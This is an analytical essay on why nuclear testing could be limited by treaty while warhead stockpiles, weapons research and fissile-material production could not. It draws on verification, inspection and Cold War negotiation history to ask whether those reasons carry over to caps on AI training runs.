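# Why nuclear testing could be limited when stockpiles and research could not, and whether the reasons apply to AI training runs

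## What a nuclear test is and what else could be limited

A nuclear test is a nuclear explosion that a government sets off to learn whether and how well a weapon design works. The United States carried out the first one in the New Mexico desert in July 1945. Since then the nuclear powers have set off more than 2,000, about half of them American. Starting in 1946 and over the following decades, governments proposed controls on nuclear weapons research, the explosive material inside bombs, finished warheads and test explosions. Only the proposals on testing led early to a treaty that the leading nuclear states kept, the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. It banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space but allowed them underground.

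The reasons for the difference are now relevant to proposals to limit artificial intelligence. Developers produce an AI model through a training run, a long computation that adjusts the model's parameters using data. A training cap would set a legal limit on the size of that computation. The test ban is an obvious precedent because it also limited one step in developing a technology and left the rest alone. Whether it is a good precedent depends on why testing was easier to limit than everything else.

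### What designers learn from a test

Physicists can calculate much about a bomb before anyone builds it, but only an explosion can settle some doubts, chiefly whether the design works at all and how large its yield is. Yield is the energy of the explosion, usually given in kilotons (thousands of tons) of TNT. Designers who already have a working bomb use further tests to make it lighter, safer to handle or more reliable. Weight matters because a bomb that fits on a missile is much more useful than one that only a large aircraft can carry.

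A state can learn from even quite small nuclear explosions. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) summarizes a 2012 report from the US National Academies on what tests of different sizes could teach a state. Explosions equivalent to less than 100 tons of TNT are useful for safety tests and for developing some low-yield weapons. With explosions between 100 tons and 1 kiloton, designers can validate some new designs and check that compact weapons work.

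How much a government gains from one more test depends on how many it has already done. By its own count, the United States carried out 1,054 between 1945 and 1992, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025). Since then it has maintained its arsenal with computer simulations and subcritical experiments, which stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction and of which it had done 34 by May 2024. The officials in charge of the arsenal seem satisfied with these substitutes. Energy Secretary Chris Wright told the US Senate in May 2026 that there was still no technical need for explosive tests, according to the Russian state agency TASS.

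A state with less test data is in a weaker position. During the negotiations for a complete ban in the 1990s, China and France both announced that they needed a last round of tests to collect enough data to stop, according to *30 years later* (2026), a short history from the International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War. China is known to have conducted 45 tests. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, has argued that a return to testing would help Russia and China catch up, because the United States has both the longer test record and the better computers. The Congressional Research Service cites this as one of the main arguments against the United States resuming tests.

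Some tests have little to do with design. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961 after a pause of almost three years, President Kennedy ordered American tests at once, and the first were small underground shots. The National Academies' chapter *Nuclear Test Bans* describes them as essentially a political reaction. Wright also allowed for such a test in 2026, when he told the senators that the president might want one for "other reasons".

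### Four things a limit could act on

A nuclear weapons programme starts with research. Scientists work out a design on paper, on computers and in laboratory experiments, many of which look like ordinary physics to outsiders. The programme then needs fissile material, the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that sustains a nuclear explosion. Producing it is usually the slowest and most expensive step for a newcomer, because it takes reactors or enrichment plants. With enough material, engineers can build and explode a test device. If the test succeeds, the state manufactures warheads in numbers and puts them on missiles and aircraft.

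The order is not fixed. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without testing the design, though three weeks earlier, in New Mexico, it had tested the plutonium design later used on Nagasaki. So a test ban alone cannot keep a determined newcomer from getting a crude bomb. Established nuclear states also repeatedly research new designs, test them and build new warheads, often with fissile material they made decades before.

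A limit on research would apply at the earliest stage and, in principle, would prevent the most. But it would require separating weapons physics from the other physics that the same people do in the same buildings.

A limit on fissile material is usually a cutoff, which bans making more of it for weapons but leaves existing stocks in place. The idea was tied to limits on testing very early. Kimball and Boese (2003), in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, recount that President Eisenhower endorsed a test ban in 1957 only if it came with international inspections and a halt to the production of weapons material. The Soviet leadership suspected that inspections were a cover for spying, so these conditions guaranteed a refusal.

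Limits on finished warheads would directly address what people fear. But a warhead is small enough to keep in a shed, so a stockpile is very hard for outsiders to count. The United States and the Soviet Union did later sign treaties on their arsenals. The last one between Washington and Moscow expired in February 2026, according to Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026). The treaty in that title bans nuclear weapons completely and came into force in 2021, and 101 countries have joined or are in the process of joining. None of the nine nuclear-armed states is among them.

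A limit on testing restricts an event: an explosion that happens at a particular moment and releases an enormous amount of energy, some of which travels across borders. A state can fully comply with a test ban and still keep every warhead it owns, continue making plutonium and pay its weapons scientists as before.

### What governments have agreed on tests

Three main agreements limit nuclear testing. The 1963 treaty allowed only underground tests whose debris stayed inside the testing state's own territory. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, but it has not entered into force because it lacks nine of the 44 ratifications it needs from states named in the treaty. India, Pakistan and North Korea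 have not signed. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed without ratifying, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. Support elsewhere is close to universal, with 188 signatures and 179 ratifications in total by 24 September 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The large powers rely on voluntary moratoria, and the United States and Russia have both talked about ending theirs. In October 2025 President Trump said that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries, and President Putin said that Russia would respond in kind to anyone else's tests. Russia's envoy in Vienna, Mikhail Ulyanov, urged states to keep their moratoria but said that it would be too optimistic to rule out a return to testing, according to RIA Novosti's *Россия примет меры при возобновления ядерных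 испытаний, заявил Ульянов* (November 2026). Neither government has announced a nuclear explosion since the exchange began.

It is unclear what Trump meant. Analysts at the Hoover Institution point out that Wright said within days that the planned tests were "not nuclear explosions", but a State Department official, Thomas DiNanno, later tied the announcement to Russian and Chinese tests that he said produced a nuclear yield. DiNanno also accused China of a secret test on 22 June 2020, which China denies. The treaty's monitoring network picked up two very small seismic events that day. The head of the organisation that runs the network said the events were far below the roughly 500 tons at which it can detect a nuclear test, and that their cause could not be determined from the data. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, said in the group's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that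 nobody had independently confirmed the American accusations.

If the accusations are true, the explosions were tiny by Cold War standards. The nuclear powers carried out 178 tests in 1962 alone, and one Soviet explosion in 1961 had a yield of 57 megatons, or 57,000 kilotons. Although the test ban is not formally in force, the only state known to have exploded a nuclear device in this century is North Korea, most recently in September 2017.

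### Why testing might have been easier to limit

The most obvious possible reason nuclear testing could be limited is that other countries can detect it from outside. The 1963 treaty contains no inspection arrangements. Each side relied on national technical means, its own sensors and satellites, which need no access to the other side's territory. Negotiators had spent years arguing over how many on-site inspections the Soviet Union would allow after suspicious underground events, and they eventually left underground tests out of the treaty. If visibility explains the limits, agreements should cover roughly only those activities that countries can detect from outside.

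Another possible reason testing could be limited is fallout, the radioactive debris from an explosion that settles back to the ground. An American test series in 1954 showed that the danger was much greater than expected, and by the middle of the decade public opposition to testing had become a political force in many countries. Stockpiled warheads also frighten people, but they don't produce fallout. If fallout was the main reason for the treaty, public pressure should have faded once testing moved underground. Kimball and Boese report that it did, and that a complete ban became harder to get as a result.

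The 1963 treaty fits both explanations, because explosions in the open air were the easiest to see and also spread the most fallout. Fallout is a poor explanation for the 1974 agreement, since the explosions it limited were already underground. Visibility does not explain its 150-kiloton limit very well either. In 1958, an international conference of scientists had concluded that a network of monitoring stations, backed by on-site inspection, could identify explosions of 1 to 5 kilotons. American scientists soon became more pessimistic, and nobody built the network as planned, but 150 kilotons was still a very high limit. The two governments seem to have also been protecting tests they wanted to carry out.

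States that already have a capability may accept a limit on it because they can do without what they would give up. Eisenhower's science advisers made this case in 1958, telling him that a test ban could be monitored and would serve American security, given how the American and Soviet weapons programmes compared. The Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, disagreed. The argument doesn't explain as well why the Soviet Union also signed a ban, since it should have had a reason to continue testing if the United States could stop because it was ahead.

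The remaining candidate explanation is that a ban holds back newcomers, the states still trying to acquire the capability. Kennedy listed this among the benefits of the 1963 treaty when he presented it to the American public. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reported similar reasoning among specialists, whose consensus was that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up. Bans that require little sacrifice from leading states often also disadvantage newcomers. The small sacrifice explains why leading states could tolerate a ban, while an advantage over newcomers would give them a positive reason to want one. It would also give newcomers a reason to stay out. China exploded its first bomb fourteen months after the 1963 signing. India withheld its consent from the 1996 treaty, which critics accused of locking in each nuclear state's existing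 level of development.

Testing may also have been limited because the limit constrained very little. Kimball and Boese write that the 1963 treaty did not impede American or Soviet weapons development and "merely drove it underground". Kennedy had won the support of the military chiefs by promising them an aggressive programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories. A ban that is easy to accept can still stop something that matters, but on this view the superpowers gave up almost nothing they needed to build better weapons. If so, the treaty is weak evidence that tests are an especially good thing to limit, and a training cap modelled on it might be accepted only because it was too loose to slow anyone down.

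This account of 1963 is hard to dismiss, although it ignores the reduction in fallout, which was real and a large part of the treaty's purpose. It explains the later restraint less well. If Hecker is right about who would gain from new tests, Russia and China have gone three decades without large explosions that would have helped them. Republican senators also argued that the 1996 treaty would handicap the modernisation of the US arsenal, and the Senate voted it down in 1999.

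The limits that failed help test all of these explanations. For example, a cutoff in fissile material production would have left the leading nuclear states' existing stocks alone while making it harder for other states to build up their own. If governments could not agree on that either, then holding back newcomers while barely affecting the leading states was not enough by itself to secure agreement.

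## Warhead stockpiles and weapons research

The first proposals for nuclear arms control, in 1946, covered almost everything from uranium mines to finished bombs. None led to a treaty, mostly because governments could not find an effective way to check each other that they would all accept.

### The Baruch Plan

The United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946 to work out how to keep nuclear energy peaceful and rid national arsenals of atomic weapons. Its members were the eleven states on the Security Council plus Canada, according to a history published by the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency. In June the American delegate, Bernard Baruch, presented his government's plan. An international authority would own or manage every nuclear activity that could threaten world security, starting with the mines, and would license and inspect the rest. Only the authority could do research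 on atomic explosives. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of violators.

The plan relied on ownership because the officials and scientists who did the preparatory work for it did not think inspection would be enough. A plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material, so inspectors at a nationally owned plant would have to work out what its owner intended. If the authority alone could own such plants, any plant it did not own would be a violation, and inspectors would only have to find it.

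The Soviet Union answered within days with a draft convention, which *The USSR Proposes Disarmament* (Potyarkin and Kortunov, 1986) dates to 19 June. It would have banned the production and use of atomic weapons, given states three months to destroy the ones they had, and left enforcement to each state's own laws. The Americans wanted controls in place before they gave up their bombs, and the Soviets wanted the reverse order.

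The IAEA history correctly attributes the failure of Baruch's plan to mutual distrust, but the plan's terms give a more specific reason. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its own bomb project while the United States still had a stockpile. Even after disposing of that stockpile, the United States would have known how to build another. The plan would have been very effective at holding back countries that didn't yet have the bomb, but the Soviet Union, the most important of them, refused it.

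### Why nobody limited research

The ban on national research into explosives would have been the hardest part of Baruch's plan to enforce. Weapons physics is hard to separate from other physics, so an inspector would have to read a laboratory's papers and question its staff to tell what the work was for. Even if the inspector found weapons research, closing the laboratory would not remove what its scientists had learned. Proposals to limit AI research face the same difficulty.

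An inspector who understood weapons research well enough to judge it would also learn how to build a better bomb. A 1951 CIA estimate, which the political scientists Coe and Vaynman found in the archives, concluded that the Soviet Union would "gain heavily" from detailed inspection of atomic research because it had little intelligence of its own in that field. The United States therefore had the most to lose from inspection of atomic research, where its lead was most important.

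The leading nuclear states have never agreed to limit their own research on warheads. The closest thing to such a limit is probably the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which prohibited several kinds of weapons design work, including computer simulations of nuclear explosions. But the deal's monitoring was much stricter for reactors and enrichment plants than for this work. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, point out that the monitoring did not extend to the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested the high explosives a bomb needs. So governments can write a research limit into an agreement, at least for a newcomer under heavy pressure, but compliance is harder to check.

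### What both sides conceded in 1955

For years after 1946, the Soviet Union demanded an immediate ban on nuclear weapons and Western governments insisted on controls. Both positions assumed that somebody could eventually confirm that the weapons were gone. In 1955 both sides admitted that confirming this might be impossible.

In March 1955, in closed talks between five governments under the UN, the Americans were the first to describe the difficulty of "accounting fully for all past production of nuclear materials". They doubted that any plan then in sight could guarantee that every weapon would be eliminated.

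The Soviet Union made a similar admission in its proposal of 10 May. *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament* (Clemens and Griffiths, 1965) quotes the proposal's warning that there were "possibilities beyond the reach of international control" for making atomic and hydrogen weapons in secret, and that an agreement claiming to prevent this would create a false sense of security. Premier Nikolai Bulganin said more bluntly the next day, "It is possible to have controllers, but not to exert control."

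The Soviet proposal still called for complete nuclear disarmament, which is hard to reconcile with that warning. It included observers at ports, railway junctions and airfields to guard against surprise attack. It also called for settling the main disputes of the Cold War, apparently in the hope that governments on better terms would accept inspection or no longer need it.

The same document contained the first proposal by a great power for a nuclear test ban. The ban would begin in the first stage of disarmament, supervised by an international commission. Over the next year the Soviet government came to say that a test ban needed no special inspection machinery. It thus treated stockpiles as impossible to check and tests as easy to check, as the visibility explanation would predict. But it also wanted to keep inspectors out of the country, which gave it another reason to claim that tests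 were easy to check.

Western delegates welcomed the May proposal at first. The French representative said it looked too good to be true. But in September the American delegate, Harold Stassen, placed a "reservation" on all the disarmament positions his government had taken before that summer. The Western governments then concentrated on measures such as aerial inspection, which could warn of an attack without requiring anyone to find every bomb.

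In a UN debate that December, the Yugoslav delegate accepted that detecting nuclear stockpiles was a formidable problem. But he argued that technical difficulties became insurmountable only when combined with a lack of trust, according to the United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the Eight Hundred and Seventh Meeting* (1955). This seems right up to a point. Governments that trusted each other could tolerate more uncertainty, but they would also have less need for the agreement.

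### How many bombs could be missing from the books

The US government's own accounts suggest that the American argument about past production described a real problem, though it might look like an excuse for avoiding disarmament. In 1996 the Energy Department reported that the United States had acquired 111.4 tonnes of plutonium between 1944 and 1994. Over those fifty years, the amounts officials measured fell short of the amounts in their books by 2.8 tonnes.

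The IAEA uses 8 kilograms of plutonium as the rough amount a state would need for a first bomb, including manufacturing losses. At 8 kilograms each, the 2,800-kilogram shortfall would be enough for 350 bombs. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms, and at that amount the shortfall would be enough for about 470.

Early measurements were poor, some plutonium stuck to the inside of pipes and equipment, and plants threw away more in their waste than they recorded, so the shortfall does not mean that anybody stole or hid material. It is 2.5 percent of the total, a reasonable result for a large industry that started in wartime. But these figures come from the owner, which had full access to the plants and records. A Soviet inspector could not have told whether the same gap came from residue in pipes or a secret reserve, and an American inspector in the Soviet Union would have had the same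 trouble.

Counting finished warheads from outside is no easier. In 1992 the CIA estimated that Russia had 30,000 nuclear weapons, give or take 5,000. *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (Fetter, 1998) notes that Russia's atomic energy minister later said the stockpile had peaked at 45,000, which cast doubt on the estimate. *Verification of Dismantlement of Nuclear Warheads and Controls on Nuclear Materials* (Drell, Callan and colleagues, 1993), a report by scientists advising the US government, found that satellites and other remote sensors were inadequate on their own for checking that a state had dismantled its warheads or stopped making fissile material.

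The uncertainty matters more when the limit is lower. Another 350 warheads would make little difference if each side had 30,000, but if both sides had promised to have none, a side that hid 350 would be the only nuclear power. The proposals of the 1940s and 1950s aimed at complete elimination, for which accounting errors matter most. This is one reason for the later interest in ending the production of fissile material for weapons, which would not require counting or reducing old stocks.

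A test ban avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on an accurate record of past tests. Whether a state has carried out ten explosions or a thousand, the other parties only need to detect any after the ban begins.

### Inspection as a source of danger

More inspectors would have reduced some of this uncertainty. Coe and Vaynman argue that states usually refuse inspectors because a rival can also use inspections to learn where a state is weak. They formally model this trade-off between transparency and security.

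In the model, one state decides whether to arm secretly while another watches it. Without inspectors, a deal can hold only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

Here λ is the chance that one attempt at arming succeeds, k is what the attempt costs, and τ is the chance that the other side notices a failed attempt. S is the total value the deal saves the two states by sparing them an arms race or a war. G is how much better off the cheater would be with its new weapons than if the deal collapsed. The factor δ, which is less than one, reduces the value of anything that comes later. The left side of the formula is the benefit a cheater risks losing, and the right side is the gain it can expect.

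If spies or satellites make τ high enough, the deal can hold without inspectors. If they do not, inspectors can raise τ. But inspectors may also learn things that would help their own government win a war, and if they learn enough, that government may do better by breaking the deal and attacking. For some weapons, any access that would let inspectors catch cheating would also be too dangerous to allow. In the model, the states then reach no agreement, even if both would prefer one to an arms race.

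The model assumes that everybody knows as soon as a state succeeds in arming. This is reasonable for a state that wants to use its new strength in bargaining, but a government that kept back 50 old warheads as insurance might say nothing for decades. The model therefore probably understates how hard it is to agree on eliminating a stockpile.

Iraq in the 1990s is an extreme example of the trade-off. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed weapons inspectors even though he had given up his banned weapons, because the United States was trying to overthrow him and was reportedly using inspection visits to contact plotters. Inspectors wanted to see his palaces because they were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. American officials took his refusals as evidence that he had something to hide.

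Soviet leaders worried about showing weakness too. Nikita Khrushchev, who led the country during the test ban talks, wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was, and that this might have encouraged an attack. At a leadership meeting in 1986, the chief of the General Staff, Sergei Akhromeyev, objected to inspections of Soviet divisions in Europe because foreigners would "see all that shame", but the politicians outvoted him.

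By then the embarrassment may have hurt the generals more than it hurt the country's security. Coe and Vaynman report that political leaders around Mikhail Gorbachev had come to see much of the military's secrecy as a way of hiding incompetence, and Gorbachev accepted inspections soon afterwards. The Americans, for their part, sometimes proposed inspections that they would have refused on their own territory, because they expected Moscow to say no and wanted credit for the offer. Some of the disagreement over inspection was therefore for show, which makes it harder to say how often the trade-off itself prevented a deal.

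Engineers can sometimes ease the trade-off. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which came from the same factory and had an identical first stage, so the Americans installed an X-ray scanner at the factory gate that measured the second stage without anyone opening the missile's container. Fetter describes a comparable American system for warheads, which compares a warhead's radiation and other measurements with those of a known example and reports only "yes" or "no". This can confirm that a warhead shown to inspectors is real, but it can't find warheads they haven't been shown.

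### What satellites could count

The later treaties that limited nuclear forces are a good test of the visibility explanation. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the numbers of missiles and bombers on both sides, with inspectors to verify the freeze. The Soviet Union rejected the inspectors, and American officials privately doubted that the United States could accept them either. In 1972 the two governments signed SALT I, which was the first treaty to limit their long-range missile forces and included no inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to reconnaissance satellites.

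SALT I limited missile launchers, meaning silos and missile submarines, because American satellites could reliably see them but could not count the missiles themselves. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s similarly limited large warships because these took years to build in shipyards that spies could watch. The same governments failed to agree on limits for aircraft and land forces.

But the balance in numbers changed between 1964 and 1972, as well as the satellites. A freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union well behind. By 1972 it had largely caught up, and it may have accepted a limit because it had less to lose. Fetter gives two further reasons for concentrating on missiles, bombers and their launchers: they are usually the most expensive part of an arsenal, and the number of warheads on long-range delivery systems largely determines what the arsenal can do.

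SALT I limited what satellites could see, which left a large gap: it did not restrict how many warheads a missile could carry, and both sides went on to fit several to each. START, signed in 1991, narrowed the gap. Its negotiators assigned each type of missile a number of warheads, and the two governments exchanged data about their forces and inspected each other's bases to check it.

New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, roughly those on missiles ready for launch plus one for each bomber. Inspectors could visit a base, pick a missile and count the warheads on it. The hosts could cover the warheads to conceal their shape.

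Satellites cannot see how many warheads are inside a missile, which looks like a problem for the visibility explanation. They could find the silos and submarines, though, so inspectors knew where to look, and the hosts had to expose only a little at a time. Neither government accepted a limit on warheads in storage, where there was no visible launcher to start from. The exceptions suggest that for governments to limit an activity, part of it must be visible, and they must be able to show the rest without giving away too much.

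### After New START

Russia suspended its part in New START's transparency arrangements in 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving no legal limit on the American and Russian long-range arsenals. Two days later, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed reports of an informal understanding that neither country would do anything drastic for six months while the two held talks.

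Russia and the United States seem to have made little progress in those six months. President Putin had offered to keep to the old limits for a year if the United States did the same. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in August 2026 that Washington had preferred to seek a better agreement that included China, and that the two governments were not in dialogue.

The stored warheads that New START did not limit now matter more. Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, told RIA Novosti in July that the United States had confirmed it was ready to put stored warheads back on its missiles and to refit some aircraft to carry nuclear weapons. He said Washington was not yet talking about a direct increase in warhead numbers. This is a Russian official's account of American plans. Either side, though, could add stored warheads to its existing missiles far faster than it could build new ones,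 and satellites would not show how many warheads it had added.

In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said US-Russian arms control talks should have begun "yesterday" and would take a long time (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). On 19 November, Presidents Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms control negotiations, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

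That morning, Trump told Fox News that he would love China to stop building nuclear weapons, but that the Chinese wanted the United States to give up 2,000 of its own in return. He called this "a hard thing" to do, although he also said a country needs only about ten. China has traditionally refused to negotiate until Washington and Moscow make deep cuts. Xi did not repeat that condition in his statement for the summit, as the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out.

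## The proposed cutoff of fissile material production

A cutoff of fissile material production would have left existing stocks alone, and so avoided most of the difficulty of counting them. It is also the closest comparison to the test ban. The same governments proposed both in the same years, often in the same document, and many American officials expected each to preserve an American lead and slow the spread of the bomb. The test ban became a treaty in 1963, but the cutoff never did.

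### The Western package of 1957

President Eisenhower discussed the cutoff at a White House meeting on 11 September 1956. Harold Stassen, his disarmament adviser, proposed that from July 1957 all new fissile material should go to non-weapons uses under international inspection. According to the Eisenhower Library's *Summary of Conference at White House* (1956), the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, Admiral Lewis Strauss, objected that the United States needed to keep stockpiling for at least two more years. It was now making in a month what it had once made in a year. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that stopping so soon would mean revising all the country's war plans. Eisenhower replied that some other way had to be found. He worried about the cost of the arms race and how hard it would be to stop other countries once they had decided to build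 the bomb.

Stassen proposed a test ban at the same meeting, and it met more resistance than the cutoff. Strauss doubted that the United States could ever stop testing. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles thought that those present could readily accept the cutoff but that the test ban needed more study, and Eisenhower agreed. So in 1956 the American government was, if anything, closer to accepting a cutoff than a test ban. Eisenhower wanted some limit on each, once inspection was in place. He said that people everywhere reacted to the radiation whenever they heard of another test.

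On 29 August 1957 the United States, Britain, France and Canada combined a test suspension and the cutoff in one offer to the Soviet Union. James Lay, secretary of the National Security Council, later circulated the text in *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* (1957). All parties would stop testing for twelve months. They would extend the suspension for another twelve only if they were making progress on an inspection system for the cutoff. After that, any party could test again unless the cutoff had taken effect. The cutoff would begin one month after an international board certified that the inspection system was ready. The package also contained ceilings on troop numbers and zones for aerial inspection, and its last section made all the provisions "inseparable".

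The Soviet Union rejected the package. The American ambassador in Moscow reported that the Soviet leaders thought it favored the West so heavily that Washington should not treat their refusal as a fair test of whether they wanted an agreement. In June 1957 the Soviets had already agreed to inspection stations inside their country to monitor a halt to testing.

### Why testing was separated in 1958

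Friendly and neutral governments also disliked the inseparability clause. In November 1957 the UN General Assembly voted down an Indian resolution for an inspected test suspension by 34 to 24, but Stassen pointed out that no African country and only four Asian ones had voted with the United States. He now wanted to negotiate a two-year test suspension separately.

Philip Farley, who handled atomic energy at the State Department, made a similar recommendation in March 1958 in *Tabs A–E to Memorandum From Farley to John Foster Dulles*. He proposed a three-year test suspension first and the cutoff as an independent measure. Otherwise, he thought a UN majority would call for an end to testing within a year or two. Because he saw little chance that the Soviet Union would accept the cutoff by itself, he suggested making it more attractive by adding a reduction to 1.8 million troops on each side.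 He expected Britain to be relieved by anything that made the cutoff less imminent.

At the end of that month the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping its own tests. In August Herter sent the White House science adviser a revised plan (*Letter From Acting Secretary of State Herter to the President's Special Assistant*). Testing would stop for three years, whatever happened to the other measures in the package. The United States would announce at the outset that it would resume testing underground if there was no agreement on an inspected cutoff by then. The cutoff, once part of the bargain, was now a condition for extending the halt in testing, and the 1963 treaty does not mention it.

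The Americans had tied the cutoff to a test ban partly in the hope that demand for the ban would help secure the cutoff. Separating them gave up much of that leverage, and there was little public demand for the cutoff itself, even though production was harmful. The plutonium works at Hanford in Washington State were becoming one of the most polluted places in the Western world. Burr (2010) notes in *We can't go on the way we are*, a collection of declassified documents, that this pollution did not come up when the National Security Council debated the cutoff in 1960. Hanford's waste mostly stayed nearby, while fallout from tests reached people in countries that had no bomb but had votes at the UN.

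The separation is good evidence that public pressure favoured a limit on testing, but weaker evidence that a cutoff was harder to carry out, because the separation also reflected which issue Moscow had chosen to press.

### What inspectors would have needed to see

American officials proposed a cutoff for several years before they studied in much detail how to check one. In January 1960 a group under Charles Coolidge, a Boston lawyer, finished a review of disarmament policy for the State and Defense Departments. An annex, which Burr summarizes, described what is now called material accountancy. Inspectors would compare the material entering a plant with the material leaving it and look for unexplained losses. They would have a good chance of noticing a diversion of more than about 1 percent of a year's production, but would probably miss a smaller one.

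American plants in 1960 were making enough material for more than 7,000 weapons a year. Had they kept running at that rate for civilian purposes, an undetected diversion of 1 percent would have been enough for about 70 weapons a year. It would have taken nearly 370 inspectors to raise suspicion of a diversion half that size at a single plant, the uranium works at Oak Ridge. One estimate put the staff of a worldwide inspection system at 13,000.

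Inspectors would also have had to look for undeclared plants. The uranium plants of the time used gaseous diffusion, which forces uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers and needs enormous buildings and a great deal of electricity. Coolidge's group warned that a new method, spinning the gas in centrifuges, would be easier to conceal. Its main report, attached to Defense Secretary Thomas Gates's *Letter From Gates to Herter*, concluded that inspection looked practicable even at declared plants only if the inspectors shared in the management. In contrast, it gave a large nuclear explosion in the atmosphere as an example of something a state could verify without inspection.

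A second panel, led by James Perkins, was more optimistic in 1961. It estimated that 350 inspectors in the Soviet Union would probably detect diversions amounting to 2 percent of the Soviet stockpile each year. This was an easier standard to meet, since a stockpile contains several years of production. But the panel still thought a "high degree of access" was essential, especially to prove that a hidden plant existed. The access would have to be mutual, so the United States might reveal some of its own production methods.

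A member of the British parliament had already asked in July 1957 whether the cutoff would mean "unlimited inspection for limited results", according to Hansard (1957), the official record of debates. The question was reasonable, because inspectors would have needed to go almost everywhere and both sides would still have kept all their bombs.

### The argument in Washington

Coolidge's group rejected the cutoff mainly because the United States might need its full production for several more years, rather than because of inspection. The group gave this as its "controlling reason". Existing defence programmes called for nearly full production until 1968. The group still thought the cutoff was the most promising proposal for limiting nuclear weapons, and wanted a thorough study of whether it would benefit the United States.

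The National Security Council debated this on 18 February 1960. Secretary of State Christian Herter said the United States had a ten-to-one stockpile advantage and that a cutoff would preserve it. Gates and General Nathan Twining, Radford's successor as chairman of the Joint Chiefs, replied that air defence and anti-missile weapons would need large amounts of fissile material. They also worried about tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used in nuclear weapons. Half of it decays in about twelve years, so a state that stopped making it would gradually lose much of its arsenal's power. The American proposals soon excluded tritium from the ban.

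Eisenhower sided with Herter. He called Gates's objections one-sided, because inspection would give the United States "broad access all through the Soviet Union". He thought even losing tritium would be tolerable if the Soviet Union lost it too. Both points were sound from an American position, but the prospect of such access gave the Soviet Union a reason to refuse. Khrushchev feared what inspectors would learn about Soviet weakness, and he turned down the cutoff when Eisenhower wrote to him about it that spring.

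By July 1961 the Joint Chiefs had conditionally dropped their opposition to a cutoff. They told the defence secretary that it "would not be disadvantageous" if it had effective verification, left out tritium, allowed each side to modernize its weapons and came with an effective test ban. They expected a freeze in mid-1963 to leave the United States with three times as much nuclear material as the Soviet Union, and thought that without a freeze the Soviets might catch up in short-range battlefield weapons. They added that their conclusion would no longer hold if the Soviet Union resumed testing, which it did less than two months later.

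### Why the Soviet Union refused

In February 1964 the Soviet negotiator in Geneva, Semyon Tsarapkin, objected to the proposed cutoff. He asked his American counterpart, William Foster, why Washington expected Moscow to accept it when the United States had been producing fissile material for five years longer.

Suppose two states make the same amount of material every year, and one started five years earlier. When the second has been producing for *t* years, the ratio of their stocks is

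(*t* + 5) / *t*.

If two states produce fissile material at the same rate but one started five years earlier, that state has twice as much as the other after the latecomer's first five years, and only a quarter more after twenty. A cutoff fixes the ratio, so the state that is behind has a reason to wait. The Soviet Union was further behind than a late start alone would have left it, because the Americans had also built far more plants. At equal rates, a five-year head start would have given the Americans a lead of about three to two by 1960, far less than the ten to one that Herter claimed.

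Foster answered that the United States had offered to hand over more of its existing material for peaceful uses than it asked of the Soviet Union. The American proposals eventually set the ratio at 60 to 40, which would still have widened the proportional American lead. If the United States had 300 tonnes and the Soviet Union 100, the three-to-one ratio that the Chiefs expected, transfers of 60 and 40 tonnes would have left them with 240 and 60, which is four to one. A 60-40 split narrows the lead only if it is smaller than three to two. American officials had worked out in 1962 that if both sides handed over equal amounts, the Soviet stockpile would run out first.

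A state can accept a gap in testing more easily than a gap in fissile material. Tests produce knowledge, and once a design works, a state can build as many copies as it has material for. It can also improve its designs through calculation, laboratory work or spying. But every new warhead needs a few more kilograms of plutonium or uranium, which those methods can't supply. The Soviet Union could keep building up its arsenal under a test ban, but a cutoff would have forced it to stop near the level it had reached while the United States turned a larger reserve into weapons. Soviet negotiators had raised this in 1957, when Stassen reported that they were worried about the lack of any limit on making new weapons from old stocks. Britain and France had the same suspicion, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, April 20, 1957*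 (1957).

A testing gap does matter to a state that doesn't yet have the designs it wants. In 1958 the State Department hoped that a test suspension would freeze an American lead in weapons technology, but the Soviet Union pressed for one. It either did not think it was behind in design or did not think being behind mattered much. By contrast, an American defence official wrote in late 1961 that Moscow was unlikely to accept a production cutoff because it had not yet met its stockpile requirements.

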